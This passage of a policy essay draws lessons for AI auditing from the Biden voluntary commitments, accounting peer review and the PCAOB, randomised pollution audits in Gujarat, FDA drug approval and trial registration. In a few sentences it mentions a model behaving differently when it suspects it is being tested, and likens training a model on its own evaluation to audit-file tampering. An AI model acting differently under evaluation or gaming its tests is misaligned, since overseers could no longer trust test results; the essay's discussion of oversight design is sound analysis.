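The Biden White House had tried something similar in 2023, when it obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies. Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models internally and externally before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the companies kept them.

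The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. A company got a point for an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

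The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had signed in 2023, including Meta, which scored 67 percent, and Nvidia, which scored 50. The companies that build the most capable models did better than the rest, but none had a perfect score.

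The weakest area was the security of model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without its safeguards. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their results. The figures differ because the summary counts the data analysis firm Palantir among the companies with no points, while the table of scores gives it full marks. On either count, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point. Some of this silence is reasonable, since a full description of security measures helps attackers. The low average for rewarding reports of flaws, 34 percent, is harder to excuse, because a company that offers a reward wants people to know about it.

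Only eight of the 16 companies had published adequate evidence of external testing, which was the closest equivalent in 2023 to the outside auditor in the new 2026 accord. Only two, Google and Inflection, could show that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority, which the accord's internal teams will also need. The highest average score, 92 percent for marking AI-generated images and sound, is misleading because half the companies made no models that generate them and got the points automatically.

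These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. The scores also cannot show how much the commitments achieved, since some companies would have tested their models anyway. Still, the companies' own claims were not a reliable substitute. Meta counted its published documents as sharing information with others, and Salesforce took credit for a reward scheme without saying that the scheme covered its AI systems.

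Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business and let the public verify them, for example through a report six months after signing. The 2026 accord does poorly on all three. It does not define "robust" controls, gives Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same duties as OpenAI, and requires no public report. The December deadlines improve only its precision. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration had recognised that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough and had followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode.

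### The accountants' own overseer

A company pays the financial auditor that checks its accounts, which investors rely on. In the mid-1970s, after several corporate scandals, committees in both houses of Congress asked whether the government should supervise these auditors. Before Congress acted, the auditors' professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, set up a peer review programme in 1977 for firms that audited public companies, and a Public Oversight Board to oversee it.

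The board had five members, mostly eminent people from outside accounting, and its own staff. Every three years, each large audit firm had another firm, often a direct competitor, examine its quality control system while the board's staff observed. The reviewers checked whether the firm had sound procedures and followed them. They generally did not examine audits that were the subject of lawsuits. A separate committee reviewed those to see whether the firm's procedures needed to change, but it did not judge whether the auditor had done wrong.

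Peer review made firms write down their procedures, and it gave smaller firms in particular a reason to train their staff. But in a quarter of a century none of the largest firms failed a review. The board could not fine or suspend an auditor, or compel evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, could discipline auditors, though it usually acted after a failure had become public.

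The audit firms funded the board through their professional association. In January 2000 an investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers found more than 8,000 breaches of independence rules, mostly partners and staff holding prohibited investments. The SEC wanted the board to examine whether other large firms had the same problem. That May the association's section for these firms told the board that it would not pay for the reviews. Until then the board had looked independent, largely because nobody had tested how its funders would respond to an inquiry they disliked. The two sides later agreed on a charter that gave the board firmer control of its budget.

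Enron, an energy company that had hidden enormous debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. About a month later, Deloitte & Touche gave a clean peer review to Arthur Andersen, the firm that had audited Enron. The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, then proposed a new private body to oversee auditors. He had discussed the proposal with the large firms but not with the existing Public Oversight Board. The board's members voted in protest that January to dissolve the board, and it closed in the spring of 2002.

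Peer review resembles the AI accord in what reviewers check as well as in who pays them. Peer reviewers also checked whether a firm's controls worked as designed, and a firm with tidy procedures could pass while one of its offices approved false accounts. An AI auditor who checks only that controls exist and operate could make the same mistake. The remedy is to examine some individual cases, such as a particular training run or alert, and find out what happened.

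### Inspectors who can punish

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires any firm that audits a company listed in the United States to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and other firms at least every three years, and its inspectors choose which audits to examine. It can demand documents, fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Listed companies, rather than the audit firms, provide most of the board's funding through a compulsory fee. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget and appoints its members.

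Under the act, companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors makes the choice instead of managers. The act also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it put auditors under an inspector. The 2026 accord copies much of this structure, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors, but it leaves out the inspector, which Congress added because the rest had failed.

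The act's rule on publication may suit AI rather well. Inspectors publish the faults they find in particular audits without naming the client. They keep their criticisms of a firm's quality control secret for a year, and publish them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. In 2011 Deloitte became the first of the four largest firms to have such criticisms published. An AI reviewer could use the same rule for security flaws, because describing a flaw before the company has repaired it is dangerous, but a flaw that never has to be disclosed is easily forgotten.

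The effect of inspection is hard to measure because the act reformed many things at once. Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States need auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some countries did not let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux used this difference to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive the coming year and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections became possible.

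The study suggests that auditors become stricter with the clients who pay them when someone else might inspect their work. However, countries that shut out foreign inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect auditing, and more warnings do not always mean better auditing. The finding is still encouraging for AI, where companies will probably keep paying their auditors for some time.

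Legal authority and a large staff have not kept the PCAOB free from pressure. Former PCAOB employees who joined KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, brought or obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff reworked some of those files in advance. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. Reworking the files was similar to training an AI model on the test used to evaluate it.

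Politicians have also intervened. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC could remove the PCAOB's members at will, and the SEC dismissed one chairman in 2021 and obtained the resignation of another in 2025. That year, the House of Representatives also voted to abolish the PCAOB and hand its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept the measure out of the final budget bill. The PCAOB kept its statutory powers, but most of its members are new and its 2026 budget was cut to about $360 million, still about 36 times what Congress appropriates for the American AI testing centre.

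### Random auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, a state in western India, has many chemical, textile and dye factories. A 1996 court order required the more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Many auditors charged less than it would have cost to measure emissions properly, which suggests that they did not always do so.

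*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked on with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, while the other 240 carried on as before.

The new system changed several things together. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could neither choose a lenient auditor nor stop paying a strict one. The fee was high enough to cover honest work. Soon after the audits, independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

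Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Suppose that every plant the auditors reported really was in violation. Then of 100 plants, 93 got a clean report, and 52 of those 93 were over the limit. A regulator who knew nothing about a plant would have put its chance of being in violation at 59 percent. After reading a clean audit, the regulator should have lowered that only to

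52 / 93 = 56 percent.

So the audit was almost worthless as evidence, much like the company-designed test in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. If that reduction applied evenly to the 52 plants above, about 10 would still get false clean reports. Adding the 41 honest ones makes 51 clean reports, so the chance that a plant with a clean report was in violation would fall to about 20 percent. This estimate is rough because the 80 percent figure covers several pollutants, not just particulates, but it shows how much information the regulator had been missing.

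Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them directly. So the change did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to roughly the 42nd. The improvement was modest, but it required no change to pollution limits or penalties. The regulator later adopted random assignment in its own audit rules.

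### What carries over to AI

The experiment supports the common worry about letting companies pick and pay their auditors, and shows that changing the terms can help quickly. It cannot show which change mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them together. Knowing that would be useful for AI, where some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others.

Repeat checks are probably the easiest. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of an auditor's tests, or go through the same logs and see whether the auditor had missed an alert. CAISSI or UK AISI could do this without new powers if a company's contract with its auditor allowed it. An invented example gives a sense of how often they would need to. Suppose that a critical report makes an auditor 30 percentage points more likely to lose a $10 million contract, so that honesty costs it $3 million on average. Suppose also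 that if a repeat check exposed a false report, the auditor would lose $20 million in other business. Honesty then pays if

chance of exposure × $20m > $3m,

that is, if the chance is above 15 percent. If a central pool assigns the work, a critical report no longer puts the contract at risk, and even occasional checks should be enough. In AI the threshold could be much higher than 15 percent, because there are only a handful of large developers and an auditor who offends one may lose a big part of its market.

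A central pool is feasible, but the Public Oversight Board's experience shows that it matters who controls it. If the Frontier Model Forum collected the fees and could refuse an invoice, the auditors would depend on the whole industry instead of a single company. It would be safer to fix the fee for several years in a contract that the companies could not reopen over an unwelcome inquiry. Congress could make the fee compulsory, as it did for accounting. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and engineers who could measure smoke from any of them. With six AI companies, each with its own systems and secrets, a randomly assigned auditor might spend the first months learning how everything worked, or might also advise a competitor. Rotation among a few approved auditors may be the nearest practical substitute, and someone other than the companies would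 have to approve them.

Measuring what a model can do differs even more from measuring a chimney's emissions. Two engineers who sample the same chimney in the same week should get similar numbers, and the law sets the limit. Two skilled teams can test the same model and disagree about what it can do because one found a better way to draw out an ability, so a mismatch would not prove that either had cheated. Controls are somewhat easier to audit, since a second auditor can usually establish whether a test environment was connected to the internet or how long an alert went unread. The companies' minimum standards, due in January, will be useful to auditors mainly if they cover facts of this kind.

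The biggest difference is that honest reports in Gujarat went to a regulator that could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. The regulator tended to save such penalties for extreme violations, which may explain why the worst polluters cleaned up most. Every plant in the experiment faced this regulator, under both the old system and the new, so the experiment did not test whether plants would have cut their pollution if honest reports had gone only to their own directors.

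This suggests that better terms of employment could make AI auditors' reports more honest even without a regulator, since most of those terms affect the auditor rather than the company. More honest reports are much less certain to change how the companies behave. Under the accord, the report goes to a committee of directors, who may well act on a flaw that could bring lawsuits or drive away customers but have less reason to act on one that mostly endangers other people. Giving the same report to an agency, as Khanna proposes, or to an insurer or a large customer would add a reader with different interests.

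## Medicines: how a reviewer gained the power to refuse

American drug companies run and pay for most trials of their own medicines, so in one respect drug review resembles the audits that AI companies have promised to commission. But the results go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency that can keep a drug off the market. The United States took more than half a century to move from a voluntary seal to this system, and Congress gave the FDA its main powers only after two disasters.

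### What "an FDA for AI" would copy

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process that would allow the release of new AI models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House soon backed away from the idea. Tech Policy Press's *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reports that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, played down the remark inside the administration. In July Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing White House adviser on AI, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

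The FDA seldom tests drugs itself, though Hassett's phrase suggests that government scientists test each one. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call its system "approval regulation". The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the company may take the next step. The agency can object to a trial's plan before the trial begins. It gets the full data, including individual patients' results, and its statisticians often redo the company's analysis. European regulators long accepted summaries instead but later moved towards the stricter American system.

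The rest of the review depends on the power to refuse, because a company that needs approval has a reason to run the trial the agency wants and disclose everything. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company earns most from its newest products. Even a rich company therefore wants a good reputation with the officials who will judge its next drug.

### A seal backed by advertising space

In 1905 the American Medical Association, the main professional body of American doctors, set up a council on standards for making and advertising drugs, according to the association's *Founding of the AMA*. No federal law then required a company to show that an ordinary drug was safe before selling it. Morris Fishbein writes in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* that the council's main purpose was to advise the editor of the association's journal on advertisements for brand-name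 medicines, many of which had secret formulas. The journal was to advertise only products of known composition and established merit.

The council could not stop anyone from selling a drug. But the journal was one of the best ways for companies to reach the doctors who might prescribe their products. To advertise there, a company had to reveal what was in the drug and defend its claims. Companies that satisfied the council could also display a seal of acceptance. Those that sold directly to the public through newspapers had much less reason to comply.

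The weak point was that the association sold the advertising space. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes* describes the drug industry as one of the association's bitterest enemies until the 1920s. After Fishbein became editor in 1924, drug advertising paid for a growing share of the association's running costs, and each refusal cost it money.

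The association ended the seal programme in 1955. It had some reasonable grounds, since federal law had covered safety for 17 years and the programme was expensive. But the association had also hired market researchers to explain its disappointing advertising sales, and they partly blamed the council's restrictions. Advertising income rose sharply in the following years. A gatekeeper can make voluntary review effective, as this one did for decades, but nothing obliged the association to keep turning down advertising income.

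### Sixty days

The first general federal drug law, passed in 1906, let officials inspect drugs and remove them after they had gone on sale. In 1937 the company Massengill sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and 107 people died. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* explains that Massengill had done no toxicity tests, which was legal. Its only offence was to call the product an elixir, a word reserved for solutions in alcohol.

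A law Congress passed in 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. According to an FDA history, officials could also delay a drug by asking for more data, although the law did not specify which tests were needed. It also did not specify how to supervise trials, as the FDA historian John Swann points out in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*.

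In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to the Food and Drug Administration to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had just joined the agency. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), it was only the second application she had reviewed, and her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy.

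Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate. Before the 60 days ran out, she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. According to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), this happened several times because she kept asking for evidence. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, pressed Kelsey, but she did not give in. He was used to easier treatment. In Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, the historian Cheryl Warsh describes his long lunches and martinis with other FDA officials, at a time when nearly every application was approved.

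In early 1961 Kelsey read in a British medical journal that some long-term users had suffered nerve damage, and she asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to severe limb deformities in newborns. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell gave up its American application in March 1962.

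Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market while the company looked for more evidence, simply by finding what it had submitted insufficient. She did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous. An AI tester at CAISI or UK AISI with the same doubts cannot hold a model back. But Kelsey's power depended on her acting in time. If the file had gone to one of the reviewers who had lunch with Murray, thalidomide would probably have gone on sale.

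The law also barely regulated trials, so Merrell could hand out thalidomide as an experimental drug while it waited for approval. More than 1,000 American doctors received the pills and gave them to about 20,000 patients, some of whom had babies with the same deformities. University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping Watch* describes how Kelsey and her team then had to track down the remaining doses.

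### Proof that a drug works

Congress had debated changing the law for years, and in 1962 thalidomide gave the reformers the support they needed. From then on, a company had to wait for the FDA's approval, however long that took. It had to submit its trial plans in advance and show that its drug was safe and, through well-controlled trials, that it worked.

The new standard also applied to about 4,000 drugs still on sale that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes how the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private scientific body that advises the government, to review the evidence the companies submitted. Between 1966 and 1969, 30 panels of six experts evaluated about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 approved uses. They found that only 12 percent of the drugs were effective for everything their makers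 claimed.

Some of the other 88 percent were still useful, since a drug fell short if even one of its claims did. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051, about three in ten, ineffective, with 167 still undecided. The ineffective drugs had been on sale for years under a federal system of review. Officials had checked whether they were safe, but nobody had been required to check whether they worked.

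The academy's panels had no more legal power than UK AISI has. Their ratings had consequences because the FDA could take a drug off the market and had a duty to act on the panels' findings. Still, companies fought removals in court, and a public health association had to sue the FDA to make it move faster.

Why hadn't the companies found out for themselves? Some invented figures show the incentive. Suppose that a company thinks its drug has a 60 percent chance of working, that it will earn $1 billion from the drug whether or not it works, because doctors cannot easily tell, and that a reliable trial costs $100 million. If the company may sell without a trial, it earns the full $1 billion. If it runs one and sells only after a success, it can expect

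0.60 × $1,000m − $100m = $500m.

The trial would therefore reduce the company's expected profit by $500 million, so the company skips it. When the law forbids sales without a successful trial, the company can expect $500 million if it runs the trial and nothing if it doesn't, so it runs the trial. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) applies this argument to AI. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to do the research.

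By the same calculation, the law also keeps some useful drugs from patients. A drug with an 8 percent chance of working has an expected value of $80 million, but the trial costs $100 million, so the company drops it. About one in twelve such drugs would have helped patients. Delays also lead to deaths. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that the FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and cites estimates that delays to drugs of this kind lead to thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame for a drug that harms people but seldom for one that arrives late, which gives them a reason to be too cautious.

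### Two periods of 30 days

Today, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA its animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. It must then wait 30 days. If the agency sees an unreasonable risk or a badly designed trial, it can order a "clinical hold", which stops the company from starting. Otherwise the trial may start if an ethics board also agrees.

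Phase 1 trials test for basic toxicity, usually in a small number of healthy volunteers. Phases 2 and 3 test safety and effect in patients, often thousands by the end. The company usually meets the FDA before phase 3 to discuss what result would count as success. It then submits everything in one application. The FDA checks the data, inspects factories and some trial sites, and sometimes consults a committee of outside experts before it decides.

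The agency can also demand further trials after approval, but it has less leverage over a company that is already selling its drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

Executive Order 14409 also provides for 30 days, but only as a maximum. An AI developer may offer the government a shorter period, whereas a drug company has to wait the full 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted a maximum of only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). After the FDA's 30 days, a few volunteers take the drug under supervision, with years of tests still to come, while an AI developer can give its model to its partners and then to the public once the order's period ends.

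| Review | What the reviewer can withhold | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Medical association's council, 1905–1955 | Advertising space and a seal | The company sells the drug without them |
| New drugs under the 1938 law | Permission to sell, on grounds of safety | The company may sell after 60 days |
| New drugs since 1962 | Permission to sell, on grounds of safety or effect | The drug stays off the market |
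| First human trials today | Permission to begin | The trial may begin after 30 days |
| AI models under Executive Order 14409 | Nothing under the order's own terms | The developer releases the model as planned |

A first human trial can go ahead if the agency doesn't object, just as sales could under the 1938 law. This rule is easier to defend for trials than for sales, because a mistake affects fewer people and the agency can still stop the trial later.

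### Fees and deadlines

The FDA's legal powers have not made it fully independent of the drug industry. By the late 1980s its reviews often took more than two years, and in 1988 over 1,000 patients and activists protested outside its headquarters for access to experimental AIDS drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return the agency accepted targets for how quickly it would decide on applications. It renegotiates those targets with the industry every five years, and fees now pay for most of its drug review.

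The targets sped up reviews as intended. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Patients got useful medicines more than a year sooner as a result. By 2001, the agency aimed to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

Faster reviews may have made approved drugs less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. Companies later withdrew more of the deadline drugs for safety reasons, and more of them later carried the most serious kind of warning. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that many approvals came just before the deadline, and that more flexible timing and steadier funding might make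 drugs safer.

The size of the effect is uncertain because FDA staff disputed some of the data, the three researchers had to publish a correction, and few drugs are ever withdrawn. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so be approved close to the deadline, in which case the deadline would not be the cause of their safety problems. However, Carpenter and three other researchers again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline in a 2012 study in the *American Journal of Political Science*. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion, which makes a causal effect more plausible.

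The deadlines are goals, and no law forces the FDA to approve a drug when time runs out. An official with doubts can miss the deadline, and the drug stays off the market. If deadlines still make approval decisions worse, testers are probably under more pressure when the AI model they are testing goes on sale at the deadline.

The fees are less dangerous than the payments to pollution auditors in Gujarat, because a company must pay them regardless of the agency's decision and cannot choose another reviewer. But every few years the industry as a whole bargains with the agency over how the agency will work. This is a form of co-design, and evidently even a reviewer with the power to refuse can be subject to it.

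### Aducanumab

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because independent monitors had concluded they were unlikely to succeed. Biogen then looked at the data again and thought that one trial showed a benefit. That June the FDA agreed to examine the data with the company in a joint working group.

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce, describes what followed, based on more than 500,000 pages of documents. FDA officials and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, and the FDA did not keep a clear record of them all. They wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, although the FDA's own statisticians disagreed with its favourable reading of the data. The agency drafted one paragraph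 itself, then asked Biogen to move it into the company's section.

None of the 11 advisers recommended approval. In April 2021 an internal council also reacted badly to the case for ordinary approval. The FDA then switched to accelerated approval, which allows a drug to be sold based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that officials think is likely to predict a real benefit. Aducanumab reduced a protein called amyloid in the brain, but whether this helped patients was in doubt. The agency spent three weeks considering the drug for accelerated approval and then approved it, initially for everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only on people with early disease. It gave the company until August 2029 to complete a trial testing whether the drug helped patients.

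Three advisers resigned in protest. The regulator had approved the drug, but the people who would have had to pay for it stopped it. Several hospitals and insurers refused to offer it, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had priced the drug at $56,000 a year and estimated that it could eventually bring in $18 billion a year. Its revenue from aducanumab in 2021 was $3 million, and it later took the drug off the market.

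In its defence, the FDA said that its officials had acted appropriately and that it had begun to adopt the recommendations, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022). Its internal review found nothing improper in the early meetings, though it concluded that the joint document had been a mistake. Working closely with a company is also reasonable when patients have no good treatment. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. It did not find malfeasance or a systemic problem, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025).

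By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this falls short of proven capture, because the documents show closeness and a strange decision but do not establish that Biogen intended to turn the agency from its duty. Outsiders still had evidence to judge the decision by, because the advisers voted in public, the statisticians' objections were in the files, and Congress obtained the emails. The AI developers' edits to the White House framework, by contrast, remain unpublished.

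### Fixed product, defined use, measurable endpoint

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation would suit frontier AI yet. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model and a customer can connect it to new tools. Either change may make the model more dangerous, and a regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product.

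The FDA also approves a drug for specific uses. Doctors may prescribe it for others, but the company may not advertise it for them. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses, so an official could not weigh all its benefits against all its risks. This is a strong objection to copying the 1962 law's requirement for proof of effectiveness. It is a weaker objection to a review that covers only a few grave dangers, as the tests for cyber and biological abilities do.

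The measurable endpoint may be the hardest part of drug review to copy for AI. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can count how often it happens in thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with AI, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst events or even be sure of having listed them all. They compare AI testing to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

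Testers have since become better at measuring what models can do. UK AISI's Zero Energy test gave a result as clear as that of most drug trials. But a break-in on a simulated network is a surrogate endpoint. It predicts real-world harm only if defenders, safeguards and criminals behave as the testers assume, and aducanumab shows how far a surrogate can mislead. AI testers also face a problem that drug reviewers do not, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated.

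*An FDA for AI?* does not rule out approval. Drug review began with powers over products already on sale and gained the power to refuse new ones later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI review could develop in the same way. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that if the worst harm from AI is very severe, waiting for a disaster to justify the next law could be a terrible way to learn.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, argues that governments should still seriously consider approval regulation, and sets out preparations to make before applying it to frontier models. The AI Now Institute is more impatient, arguing that rich technology companies already budget for fines but that no company can pay its way past a regulator that controls entry to the market.

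The main argument against drug-style approval for AI models is that it would take too long. *Out of Control* notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach registration, while AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months. Most of those years go to research and trials, and Carpenter and Ezell similarly note that most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. But even the FDA's standard ten-month review would use up most of a model's commercial life. An AI regulator would need to decide in weeks, which would require more staff and earlier access than any reviewer has now. *Out of Control* also warns that small companies might be unable to afford the process, and that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech would violate the First Amendment. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval system like those for drugs,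 aircraft or nuclear reactors would be constitutional.

The Cato Institute dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks the government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 was worse. The FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a law that limits its powers, and a company can challenge the decision. Anthropic had none of these protections, and the company itself asked for a statutory process.

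David Sacks reportedly worried that the voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, even after officials had rewritten the order to rule out licensing. Drug review did become mandatory, but the medical association's seal did not become law by itself. Congress acted in 1938 and 1962 because people had been hurt and the existing review had visible gaps.

The clinical hold might transfer from drug law to AI sooner than a licence to sell. Both the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 and Merrell's distribution of thalidomide happened during tests, so a review just before release would have come too late for either. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug on a shelf endangers almost nobody, while an unreleased model can be stolen or misused, and they ask whether some development work should need its own approval. The nearest equivalent to a clinical hold would require a developer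 to file its plan for containing a dangerous test, wait a fixed time, and not begin if the reviewer objects. The reviewer would have to judge only whether the test could reach the internet and whether someone would be watching it, not whether the model was safe for every use.

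## Clinical trial registration: a voluntary rule, a gatekeeper and a weakly enforced law

A drug company that wants the FDA's approval must file its trial plans with the agency in advance. Registration makes part of the plan public, because researchers enter the trial in an open database before the first patient enrols and state what they will measure. Congress first required registration but set no fines for failing to register. Medical journals then refused to publish unregistered trials, and Congress later added heavy fines, which the FDA has apparently never imposed.

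### Choosing the result afterwards

A trial usually measures many things, and luck can make some of them look good. Suppose that a drug does nothing, and that a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a benefit by accident. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent.

Researchers who can pick their main result afterwards could therefore report success for a useless drug 40 percent of the time. If they have to name one outcome in advance, the chance falls to 5 percent. A public entry also lets outsiders notice when a trial has gone unreported.

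In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) measured what happens without such a record. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and looked for the same trials in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51 percent) positive, but 48 of the 51 published trials (94 percent) looked positive in the journals.

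All but one of the positive trials were published in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished, and 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed success. Those 11 articles highlighted a favourable result instead of the disappointing one the researchers had planned to report, and nine of them omitted the planned result altogether. The drugs did beat placebo in the full data, but their average effect appeared about a third larger in the journals.

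Companies had to give the FDA every trial, analysed by methods fixed in advance, so its reviewers knew all this, but doctors who relied on the journals did not. A regulator with the power to refuse a drug can therefore be well informed while the people who use its decisions are misled. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held trials back from publication or editors had rejected them, so the journals, which later helped to reduce the problem, may have been partly to blame for it.

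### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for the effect of registration in 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

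Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the main one, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56 percent) could have reported success, almost exactly the earlier rate. This suggests that registration contributed to the fall, but Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that it did, and a comparison of two periods cannot separate its effect from that of other changes. They ruled out the possibility that later trials compared drugs with more effective alternatives, because about 60 percent of trials used a placebo in both periods. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The funder had also become more involved in designing trials.

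The dates in their list give another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the American registry opened, so their researchers may have registered them before publishing but probably not before starting. Registering a trial after it has started still limits what researchers can say at the end, but it is a weaker commitment than registration is supposed to secure.

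### The journals' deadline

In a 1997 law, Congress ordered the creation of a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and required researchers to register trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The law set no fine for failing to register. The registry gained roughly 200 trials a month in its first five years.

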